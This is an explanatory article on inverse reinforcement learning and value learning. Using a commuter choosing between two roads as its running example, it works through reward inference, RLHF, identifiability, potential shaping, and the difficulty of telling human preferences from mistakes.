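# Inverse reinforcement learning and value learning: what a model learned from people can and cannot know

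## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why was it expected to teach machines human values?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do, and the name also covers the methods that attempt this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical measure of success, called the reward, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In IRL, the machine starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists psychology, control theory and artificial intelligence among the fields that took it up.

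Inverse reinforcement learning was attractive partly because people are bad at writing goals down. A programmer who rewards a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up also unintentionally rewards it for tipping the dirt back onto the carpet and starting again. If a machine could work out goals from human behaviour, nobody would have to write the full list. Russell suggested that robots might learn human values by observing people, including values nobody would think to mention, such as not cooking the family cat. Giving a machine its goals by having it learn what people want is called value learning. How far it can go depends on how much people's behaviour reveals about what they want, which is easiest to see in an example small enough to work by hand.

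### A commuter and two roads

A commuter drives to the office every morning and can take either of two roads. The highway takes 20 minutes and the river road takes 30.

The standard way to describe this formally is as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the commuter can be in (at home, at the fork, on the highway, at the office), and its actions are what the commuter can do in each state. Its transition probabilities give the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

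A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Always take the highway" is a policy, and so is "take the river road one morning in four". A reward function gives each state and action a number that stands in for how much the person wants to be there or do that. Nobody supposes that commuters carry such numbers in their heads. The value of an action is the total reward that follows from it, averaged over chance outcomes. Later rewards usually count for a little less. The second reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the third by γ², and so on. For a half-hour drive the discount makes no practical difference, so the rewards can simply be added.

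If each minute of driving counts as −0.1 for the commuter, the highway is worth −2 and the river road, on time alone, is worth −3. But the commuter may like driving along the water. If that is worth v, the river road is worth −3 + v. An observer can read the driving times off a map but can't observe v directly.

### Working backwards from the drive

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), restate the problem as Russell first set it out. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent's senses take in, and a model of the environment, and has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In the commuter example, the behaviour is a log of which road the car took each morning, the sensory measurements might include the traffic report on the car radio, and the model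 is the map with its driving times. The observer has to determine v from these.

Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), restated the problem in terms of Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms. Two need the agent's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which is closer to what an observer gets. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: acquiring a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

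To infer reward from behaviour, the observer needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed optimality: the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the machine learns from, always takes an action with the highest value. Suppose the observer has narrowed v down to two possibilities, 0 for someone indifferent to the river and 3 for someone who loves it. An optimal commuter with v = 0 always takes the highway, because −2 is higher than −3. With v = 3, the river road is worth 0 and the commuter always takes it, so the observer can tell which value is correct after one morning.

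The trouble starts on the second morning, if the commuter takes the other road. No optimal commuter of either kind would do both, so the assumption leaves the onlooker with no reward function that fits. Real people do this all the time. (There is also a difficulty in the opposite direction, which Russell had noticed from the start: as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward function.)

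The usual repair is to assume that people choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. In symbols,

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a),

where P(a) is the probability of action a, "∝" means "is proportional to", and β is a number that says how sharply the person's choices follow the values. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer and closer to always choosing the best. The formula has the same shape as the one physicists use for how particles spread over energy levels, and researchers accordingly speak of Boltzmann rationality. Ramachandran and Amir use it with the value of each action under the best possible behaviour afterwards, and they interpret the parameter (α in their notation) as the observer's degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

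With β = 1 and v = 0, the commuter takes the river road with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻² + e⁻³), or about 0.27. If v = 3 instead, the probability is e⁰ / (e⁻² + e⁰), or about 0.88. Both kinds of commuter use both roads, but in different proportions.

The onlooker can use Bayes' rule to infer v from these figures. Suppose the onlooker starts by thinking v = 0 and v = 3 are equally likely, then one morning sees the car on the river road. The probability that v = 3 rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. Each further river morning multiplies the odds that v = 3 by about 3.3, and each highway morning divides them by about 6. A highway morning changes the odds more because a river-lover is much less likely to take the highway than an indifferent driver is to take the river road.

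| Mornings observed | Probability that v = 3 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| one river | 0.77 |
| two river | 0.91 |
| three river | 0.97 |
| three river, then one highway | 0.85 |
| one highway only | 0.14 |

The mixed record, which was inconsistent with the optimal model, now only lowers the onlooker's confidence. How much each drive changes that confidence depends on β. A single morning drive along the river would take the probability to 0.95 with β = 3, but only to 0.54 with β = 0.1. A drive is stronger evidence if the commuter chooses carefully, and the onlooker has had to assume how carefully the commuter chooses.

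Multiplying the evidence morning by morning also assumes that the commuter's policy does not change over time. Ramachandran and Amir make that assumption explicitly, and they also assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the reward rather than, say, choosing roads at random to learn about them. They then prove that a machine that still has several candidate reward functions should average them, weighted by probability, and act optimally for the average. After one highway morning, the onlooker's average v is 0.14 × 3, or about 0.42. The river road is then worth −2.58 on average, so a machine driving on the commuter's behalf should take the highway.

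They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The simulated demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. One had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best one, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The rewards the method inferred were substantially closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies built on them lost less reward. They could check this only because they had written the true rewards themselves.

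### Twenty-five taxi drivers

A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) tackled a real version of the commuter's problem, using GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. It modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 possible moves between them. Each segment had features such as road type, speed and number of lanes, and each turn was classed as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. The reward for a route was a weighted sum of 22 counts of these road and turn features, and the algorithm had to find the weights.

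Ziebart and colleagues' version of noisy choice applies the exponential formula to whole routes rather than to one action at a time. The two methods give the same probabilities when there is only one fork, as in the commuter's case, but differ when there are more. Suppose the river road later splits into two branches, each exactly as good as the highway. A model that chooses action by action gives the highway a probability of one half and each branch one quarter, while a model over whole routes gives each of the three one third. Ziebart and colleagues considered the first result a defect, since equally good routes get different probabilities merely because of where the junctions are.

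They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Most of the gain came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the choice between two kinds of noise added only 1.5 points. Nobody had a list of the drivers' true preferences to compare with the learned ones, so the experiment measured only how well the model predicted routes. They also pooled all 25 drivers into one set of weights, which they described as the drivers' collective utility function.

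*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021), a study of driving data from a large Brazilian city, explains the noise differently. It assumes that drivers always choose optimally, and that their choices look random only because the observer does not see everything that matters to them. The commuter who takes the highway on a Tuesday may have had an early meeting. The two explanations overlap so much mathematically that the model of Ziebart and colleagues is a special case of the random utility model. But this explanation treats the commuter's Tuesday route as exactly what the commuter wanted, rather than as a mistake.

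### Why not simply copy the driver?

Instead of inferring a reward, a machine could learn the policy directly, for example that people turn left at this fork at this hour. Copying requires neither a map nor a theory of how well the commuter chooses, so why infer a reward at all?

Ng and Russell answered that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The Pittsburgh experiment illustrates the succinctness. A full policy has to specify what to do on each of 300,000 road segments for every possible destination, while the reward function needs only 22 weights.

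Transfer is probably the more important argument. Suppose roadworks lengthen the highway trip to 45 minutes. A machine that copies a commuter with v = 0 still takes the highway on 73% of mornings, as the commuter did before the roadworks. A machine that has learned how much the commuter dislikes each minute of travel calculates that the highway is now worth −4.5 and the river road −3, and it switches to the river road without having seen anyone do so. Ramachandran and Amir point out that someone who has the reward function can compute a new policy whenever the environment changes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues say in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that their model of taxi drivers' preferences generalises to situations it has not seen. This works only if the learned number is right. If the commuter avoided the river road because of a dangerous bend and the machine attributed the choice entirely to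 travel time, the error will show when the roadworks begin.

The most ambitious hope was that the machine might do better than its teacher. The commuter with v = 0 and β = 1 takes the slower road on 27% of mornings, for an average reward of −2.27 a trip. A machine that copies the commuter faithfully gets the same average, but one that infers the reward and then maximises it takes the highway every day and averages −2. The Gradient describes the hope more generally, as one for systems that learn from a wide range of human data and then perform tasks beyond the ability of human experts.

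But the gain of 0.27 is real only if the river mornings were slips. If the commuter had unseen reasons for taking the river road, as in the Brazilian model, a machine that never takes it has made the commute worse while calculating that it has improved it. The choice between these two interpretations of noise made little difference to predicting routes, but it matters a great deal once a machine acts on what it has inferred.

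### One task, or everything a person values

Much of the early work aimed at single tasks. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng used driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off different considerations. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the machine already has, and used IRL to look for the weights.

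A machine can do as well as the demonstrator without learning the right weights. The commuter with v = 3 uses the river road on 88% of mornings, and over many trips averages 28.8 minutes of driving and 0.88 river views. Any machine that matches both averages earns the same average reward, whatever weights the commuter gives to minutes and views, because the reward is the sum of those two quantities, each multiplied by its weight. Ziebart and colleagues rely on the same guarantee. The approach also worked in practice. Abbeel, Ng and their colleague Adam Coates used apprenticeship learning to make a helicopter fly flips, rolls and loops, manoeuvres for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

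Writers on AI safety call this kind of aim narrow value learning, which means learning enough about what someone wants to be useful to them in a limited job. Ambitious value learning would mean learning everything the person wants, well enough that a very capable machine could act on it in every part of life. An ambitious learner would have to know how the commuter weighs the river against an extra half hour with the children, whether the commuter would want the riverbank paved over to shorten the drive, and what the commuter wants for people who never use either road.

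Although the two projects use the same mathematics, success in one doesn't justify confidence about the other. The guarantee about matching averages holds because the machine stays close to what the demonstrator does, in a setting the demonstrator knows, and because someone has specified beforehand that minutes and views are what count. A machine meant to improve the world on people's behalf will bring about situations that no demonstrator has ever been in. In those situations, it will have no demonstrated average to match and will have to rely on its inferred reward function alone.

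IRL still looked like a promising route to the ambitious goal because the data was so plentiful. Most machine learning of the time needed examples that people had labelled for the purpose, whereas IRL could in principle learn from the records of behaviour that people leave everywhere, in films, histories, novels and logs of clicks. If behaviour is evidence about values, that evidence is nearly limitless. But the records first have to be sorted into states and actions, and whoever sorts a film has to decide whether a flinch, for example, counts as something the person chose.

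### Asking people to compare

The form of reward inference in widest use today needs no demonstrations. A person looks at two outcomes and says which is better.

The standard formula for such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of outcomes A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

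This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. When the commuter is shown a description of each drive and asked which is better, the probability that they answer "river" is again 0.27 if v = 0 and 0.88 if v = 3. One such answer raises the onlooker's probability that v = 3 from 0.50 to 0.77, just as one river morning did. The inference is the same, but it now uses the commuter's answers instead of their driving.

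For essays or computer programs, nobody can list the candidate reward functions and apply Bayes' rule to each. Engineers instead train a neural network, the reward model, to give any output a score. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure uses the formula to compute the probability of the person's actual choice, then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to match the choices as closely as the network allows. This usually produces a single best-fitting reward function, whereas the Bayesian onlooker would have kept a range of possible ones.

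Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to score well on such a reward model. For a language model, engineers usually start with a network that has learned to continue text and train it further on example answers written by people. They then have it produce several answers to the same prompt, people rank the answers, and the engineers split the rankings into pairs to train the reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all trained their assistants this way.

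People can use comparisons to teach a model behaviour they can't demonstrate. According to The Gradient, people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, but almost none could specify the right sequence of joint movements. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of pairs of short video clips to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Training it from demonstrations would have required someone who could steer the robot through a backflip.

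The morning log records what the commuter does, while the questionnaire records which of two descriptions the commuter says they prefer. A person may sincerely prefer the river road when comparing descriptions and still drive the highway every day. Applying the same formula correctly, an onlooker with the log would conclude that v is probably 0, while an onlooker with the questionnaire would conclude that it is probably 3.

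### Behaviour, beliefs, preferences and facts

"Learning from people" can therefore mean several things, and a model may have learned one of them without the others.

The model may have learned the commuter's behaviour, which is to take the river road on 88% of mornings, more often in summer and never when it snows. It can learn this without representing the commuter's reasons. A table of past frequencies would be enough, and in familiar conditions it might predict as well as any other method.

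It may instead have learned something about the commuter's beliefs. A commuter who wrongly thinks the highway takes 40 minutes will favour the river road without caring about the river at all. The onlooker in the worked example implicitly assumed that the commuter knew the driving times. Without that assumption, three mornings on the river road are weaker evidence about v.

IRL tries to infer how much the commuter minds an extra minute of travel and how much they value the view. These preferences never appear in the data, so the onlooker can infer them only by making assumptions about what the commuter believes and how reliably the commuter acts on those beliefs.

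In the IRL problem as Russell posed it, the observer starts with a model of the environment, which includes facts about the world such as how long the highway takes. A system that learns only from human behaviour and testimony isn't given these facts. It can learn that drivers avoid the highway at eight o'clock, and perhaps that they believe it is slow then. But whether it is slow depends on the traffic, and measured travel times are better evidence of that than what drivers do or say.

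## If people chose perfectly, would their behaviour reveal what they want?

Suppose the commuter never makes a mistake, has no false beliefs about the roads, and drives past the observer every morning forever. The observer has a correct map and knows exactly how the commuter turns rewards into choices. Even without the ambiguity that human error and mistaken beliefs add, the commuter's behaviour leaves much about their rewards undetermined. Researchers call a reward function identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out.

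The simplest rival explanation of the commuter's behaviour is that the reward is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to the commuter, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further observation cannot rule this out, because someone who doesn't care may act just like someone who does. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent people would therefore misjudge some people who aren't indifferent.

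Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change behaviour either. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. They also prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every state leaves behaviour unchanged, in a setting where the agent collects rewards forever. But a commute ends, so adding a constant can change which route is best. If each minute of driving has a reward of −0.1 and the observer adds 0.2, each minute now has a reward of 0.1, and the slower road becomes the better one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only where the length of the episode is fixed or controlled.

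Perfect choice also hides how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. The highway was worth −2 and the river road −3 + v, so a flawless commuter takes the river road every day whether v is 1.5 or 300. If the commuter chooses noisily and the observer knows β, the observer can work out v from how often the commuter takes each road. The log odds of taking the river road are β(v − 1), so with β = 1, a long-run frequency of 88% means that v is 3. The observer has to know β because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

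### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity comes from moving reward around in time. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward r for each move with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, follow any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

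[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). If the trip never ends, the discount shrinks the leftover term at the far end to zero, provided Φ is bounded. If the trip ends, Φ has to be zero at the final state. So every policy's total from s₀ shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

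Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for engineers who wanted to add hints to a machine's reward without changing what the machine would eventually do. They also showed that, apart from scaling, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve that behaviour unless one knows more about the environment. The first result also means that an observer cannot tell a reward function from any of its shaped versions.

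Noisy choices don't help distinguish reward functions that differ only by shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof for the standard model in which people choose by the exponential formula and account for their own future noise when valuing an action. Shaping subtracts Φ(state) from the value of every action available in a state. This multiplies all the exponentials by a common factor, which cancels when they are turned into probabilities. Kang also restates the converse, that two reward functions produce the same behaviour in this model only if they differ by shaping, and credits it to the economists Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, with the exception that rewards can take any value in situations the demonstrator never enters.

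### Coffee or the view

Suppose now that the river road passes a café, where the commuter always stops. There are three states: home, café and office. At home the commuter can take the highway straight to the office or the river road to the café. At the café the only action is to have a coffee and walk to the office next door. Here are two reward functions for this commuter, again without a discount.

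| Action | Coffee reward | View reward |
|---|---|---|
| home: highway to office | −2 | −2 |
| home: river road to café | −3 | 0 |
| café: coffee, then office | +3 | 0 |
| **Total by highway** | −2 | −2 |
| **Total by river road** | 0 | 0 |

Under the coffee reward, the commuter tolerates a slow drive to get coffee. Under the view reward, the drive is pleasant enough to make up for its length, and the coffee is worth nothing. The view reward is the coffee reward shaped with a potential of 3 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Both rewards add up to the same totals, so the two commuters behave identically, whether they choose perfectly or noisily. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

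Suppose the coffee reward is the true one, but a machine that drives the commuter to work has learned the view reward. On an ordinary morning this does no harm, because the machine takes the river road and the commuter gets the coffee. It also does no harm if roadworks add 25 minutes to the river road, because the river total then falls to −2.5 under both rewards and both favour the highway.

Then the café closes, and the river road leads straight to the office. Under the coffee reward, the river road is now worth −3 and the highway −2, so the commuter would switch. Under the machine's reward, the river road is still worth 0, and the machine keeps taking it, which leaves the commuter worse off by 1 every morning.

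This is consistent with the proof, which holds in any environment as long as Φ(next state) refers to the place where the action now ends. But the machine has no access to Φ. It has a single number for "take the river road", which already includes the café's potential. The two explanations remain equivalent if the penalty for taking a road changes, but they can predict different choices if the road leads somewhere new.

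### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the ambiguity for a long list of data sources. For each one they ask which changes to the reward would leave even an infinite supply of the data exactly as it was. Some of their results, in plain words:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What can still vary |
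|---|---|
| Every action a flawless demonstrator might take, in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions best |
| Exact action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards in places nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for moves that cannot happen |
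| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments more; rewards for moves that cannot happen |

Comparisons of fragments are so informative because they can isolate a single step. If an observer could ask the commuter to compare the coffee stop with nothing at all, the observer would soon know whether it was worth 3 or 0, provided the commuter judged the stop by itself. Noisy comparisons again reveal more than error-free ones, because how often the answers disagree shows how far apart two options are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

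To illustrate "redistribution" in the table, suppose the highway jams on half of all mornings, and the observer allows the reward to depend on whether it does. An average reward of −2 could come from −1 on a clear morning and −3 in a jam, or from +5 and −9. The commuter has to choose a road before knowing whether the highway is jammed, so only the average affects the choice. If the city then retimes its traffic lights so that jams happen one morning in ten, the highway's average reward becomes −1.2 in the first case and +3.6 in the second.

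Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go arbitrarily wrong. If an action's consequences have changed, then for any average value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the present state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, but shaping can still cause errors, as in the café example.

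They consider an ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they study meet this test when the use is computing the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons do not, because the order of two outcomes does not show whether a gamble between them is worth taking. The guarantees for demonstrations mostly disappear once the environment changes. This matters because transfer to new conditions was a main reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the driver.

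### Watching people in more than one world

Observing one morning when the café was closed would have settled the question about the coffee. Amin and Singh build on this idea by separating two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers the choice of units and the all-zero reward, and no experiment removes it. They regard the units as superficial, since two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in every possible environment express the same incentives. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would produce different behaviour in others.

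Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, may be mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

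If the observer can build any environment, a few experiments are enough to reveal what the agent wants. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until it finds the point where the agent would switch. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always chooses perfectly.

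Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such control over a real agent's world. To study a commuter this way, an observer would have to build a road that leads with probability 0.3 to the best situation of the commuter's life and otherwise to the worst. So Amin and Singh also studied an observer who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had none. When the observer used a single maze, even the best estimate from a large number of mazes and settings was off by more than 5 for the reward of at least one square.

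A machine needs to learn from varied environments even when the person cooperates with it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the original work on cooperative IRL, in which a person and a machine act together and only the person knows the reward at first, considered a single environment and so had the same problem.

### Adding an assumption to get one answer

An observer who can't change the environment can still identify a unique reward by making an extra assumption. Economists have long done this by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor action, and fixing its reward in advance. Shaping leaves one free number per state, the state's potential, so one known reward per state is just enough to determine all the others.

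Kang sets out three steps for recovering rewards from choices. First, the ratio between the frequencies of two actions gives the difference between their values, so a split of 88% to 12% puts the river road's value 2 above the highway's. Second, the anchor action's known reward gives an equation for each state, linking its value to the values of the states the anchor leads to. Together, these equations have only one solution. Third, an action's reward is its value minus the discounted value of where it leads.

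In the café example, the observer might anchor the rewards for the highway and the coffee stop, with the highway fixed at −2. If the coffee stop is fixed at 0, the calculation returns the view reward; if it is fixed at 3, the calculation returns the coffee reward. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it rules out no pattern of behaviour, so behaviour can't show that the anchor is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the choice of anchor makes no difference when comparing policies under the same transition probabilities and discount. The choice does matter for predicting what happens when those change, and for interpreting the reward itself.

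The justification therefore has to come from outside the data. In an economic model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, and the analyst writes the cost of a new engine into the model, which seems reasonable. Many models instead set the reward of doing nothing to zero in every state. That is much harder to defend if the states differ in ways people care about. For example, doing nothing for a patient in pain may not be worth the same as doing nothing for a patient who feels well.

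Recent work loosens the requirement. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes a known average reward in each state, averaged over the actions of some reference way of acting. The anchor action is the special case where the reference always takes the same action. *Just Classification* makes the same kind of assumption and suggests that in medicine the average could come from records of how patients fared under standard care. The assumption would then rest on evidence, provided the recorded outcomes measure what the doctors were trying to achieve.

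Another approach restricts the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2017, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the machine's, and tries to split what the classifier learns into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that the split is unique if the reward depends only on the state, the outcome of each action is certain, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward that fits, such as the one that changes least often over time or needs the fewest features. They cite Occam's razor and argue that simpler rewards are easier to interpret, which is a good argument only when people's aims are stable.

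Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume that nobody has any such knowledge. They consider it too optimistic to pick an arbitrary reward that fits the behaviour, and think preparing for the worst one can be too cautious, so they take the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of rewards that fit. The average depends on where the boundary is drawn. Ramachandran and Amir had suggested giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies, because more of those rewards support them. They redraw the boundary so that every policy the demonstrator might have shown gets equal weight. They justify this as a way to treat policies equally when there is no information to favour any of them, and don't claim that real people's rewards are distributed this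 way. They also note that the method may not treat policies equally in a new environment.

For a flawless demonstrator, the centroid gives 1 to each action the demonstrator took and 0 to the alternatives in the states the demonstrator visited. For the noisy demonstrator in Kang's proof, it is the logarithm of the probability of each action. *Just Classification* derives the same logarithm differently, as the trivial reward that reproduces any such behaviour when nobody imposes a normalisation. The average of the explanations is therefore the behaviour rewritten as a reward, and a machine using it would keep taking the river road after the café had closed. Lazzati and Metelli tried their method in a grid where, in the new environment, the left arrow moved the agent right and the up arrow moved it down. The resulting policies largely pressed the same arrows as the demonstrator had.

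## Can a person's preferences be told apart from their mistakes?

An observer who knows exactly how the commuter turns rewards into choices can work out v from how often the commuter takes the river road. Nobody knows this about a real person. A commuter who takes the slower river road every Friday may love the river, or may forget every Friday that the highway is faster, and the log of drives looks the same in both cases.

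In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, isolated this problem by assuming away all the others. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For the commuter, the table would cover every kind of weather and every possible road network, and include the commuter's answer to any question the observer might ask. The observer has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open.

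Inferring a person's preferences stays hard even when the observer has a table that perfectly predicts what the person does. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this table leaves nothing to improve. The observer still has to separate what the person did because they wanted to from their mistakes, and accuracy doesn't help with that. Christiano therefore thought that the model of human error was most of the problem, since it determines which parts of a person's behaviour a machine should keep.

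Christiano didn't expect modelling human error to be any easier than modelling all of human behaviour. Researchers usually treat error as random noise added to a rational agent, but people's decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what a person's brain is optimising would probably be reproductive success, which is not what the person wants help with. Christiano thought cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but was more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

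Christiano made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. His example was driving from one place to another, and later results support him. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

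### Any reward fits some planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states this worry as a theorem. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and wants to find R.

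The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner p turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, let p return π whatever reward function it receives. The commuter's behavior is therefore consistent with any reward function, including one that rewards sitting in traffic.

A more ordinary-looking planner causes the same problem. The commuter with v = 0 and β = 1 dislikes driving and takes the river road on 27% of mornings. A second commuter, with β = −1, tends to choose worse actions over better ones and enjoys driving, at +0.1 a minute. The highway is worth 2 to this commuter and the river road 3, so the probability of taking the river road is e⁻³ / (e⁻² + e⁻³), which is again 0.27. If roadworks lengthen the highway trip to 45 minutes, both commuters take the river road on 82% of mornings. The choices are the same whether a commuter dislikes driving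 and usually picks the better road or enjoys driving and usually picks the worse one.

Watching the commuter on a day when the café was closed could settle whether they came for the coffee. But no such experiment can separate the two explanations here, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R fit someone's behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of every reward before doing what p would do. The difference matters a great deal, though, when a machine acts on the commuter's behalf. If it has inferred that the commuter loves driving, it will take the river road every day, and if it can choose any route, it will drive around until the petrol runs out.

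Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on regret, the reward lost by not acting in the best way for the true reward function. Without any assumption about the planner, every policy a machine could follow has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Suppose a machine has to pick one of two roads for the commuter, and each road may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which happens if the machine takes a road worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A machine that always takes the highway risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a fair coin gets 0 on average in the same situation, so its regret is 1, and no other way of choosing has a better worst case.

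A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound for machines with corrupted reward signals. The bound also describes only the worst case, and gives no reason to think the commuter's reward function is likely to be that bad. An observer with sensible expectations about people would presumably do better, but we would still have to explain where those expectations come from.

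### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule called Occam's razor. A love of driving combined with a skill at avoiding it seems contrived, so perhaps an observer could find the right pair by looking for the simplest one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this with three deliberately absurd pairs, which they call degenerate. They assume that a policy fixes one action in each situation, so suppose the commuter always takes the highway from Monday to Thursday and the river road on Fridays. All three pairs fit this timetable perfectly.

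| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the timetable whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Copy the commuter, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Anything the commuter wouldn't do |

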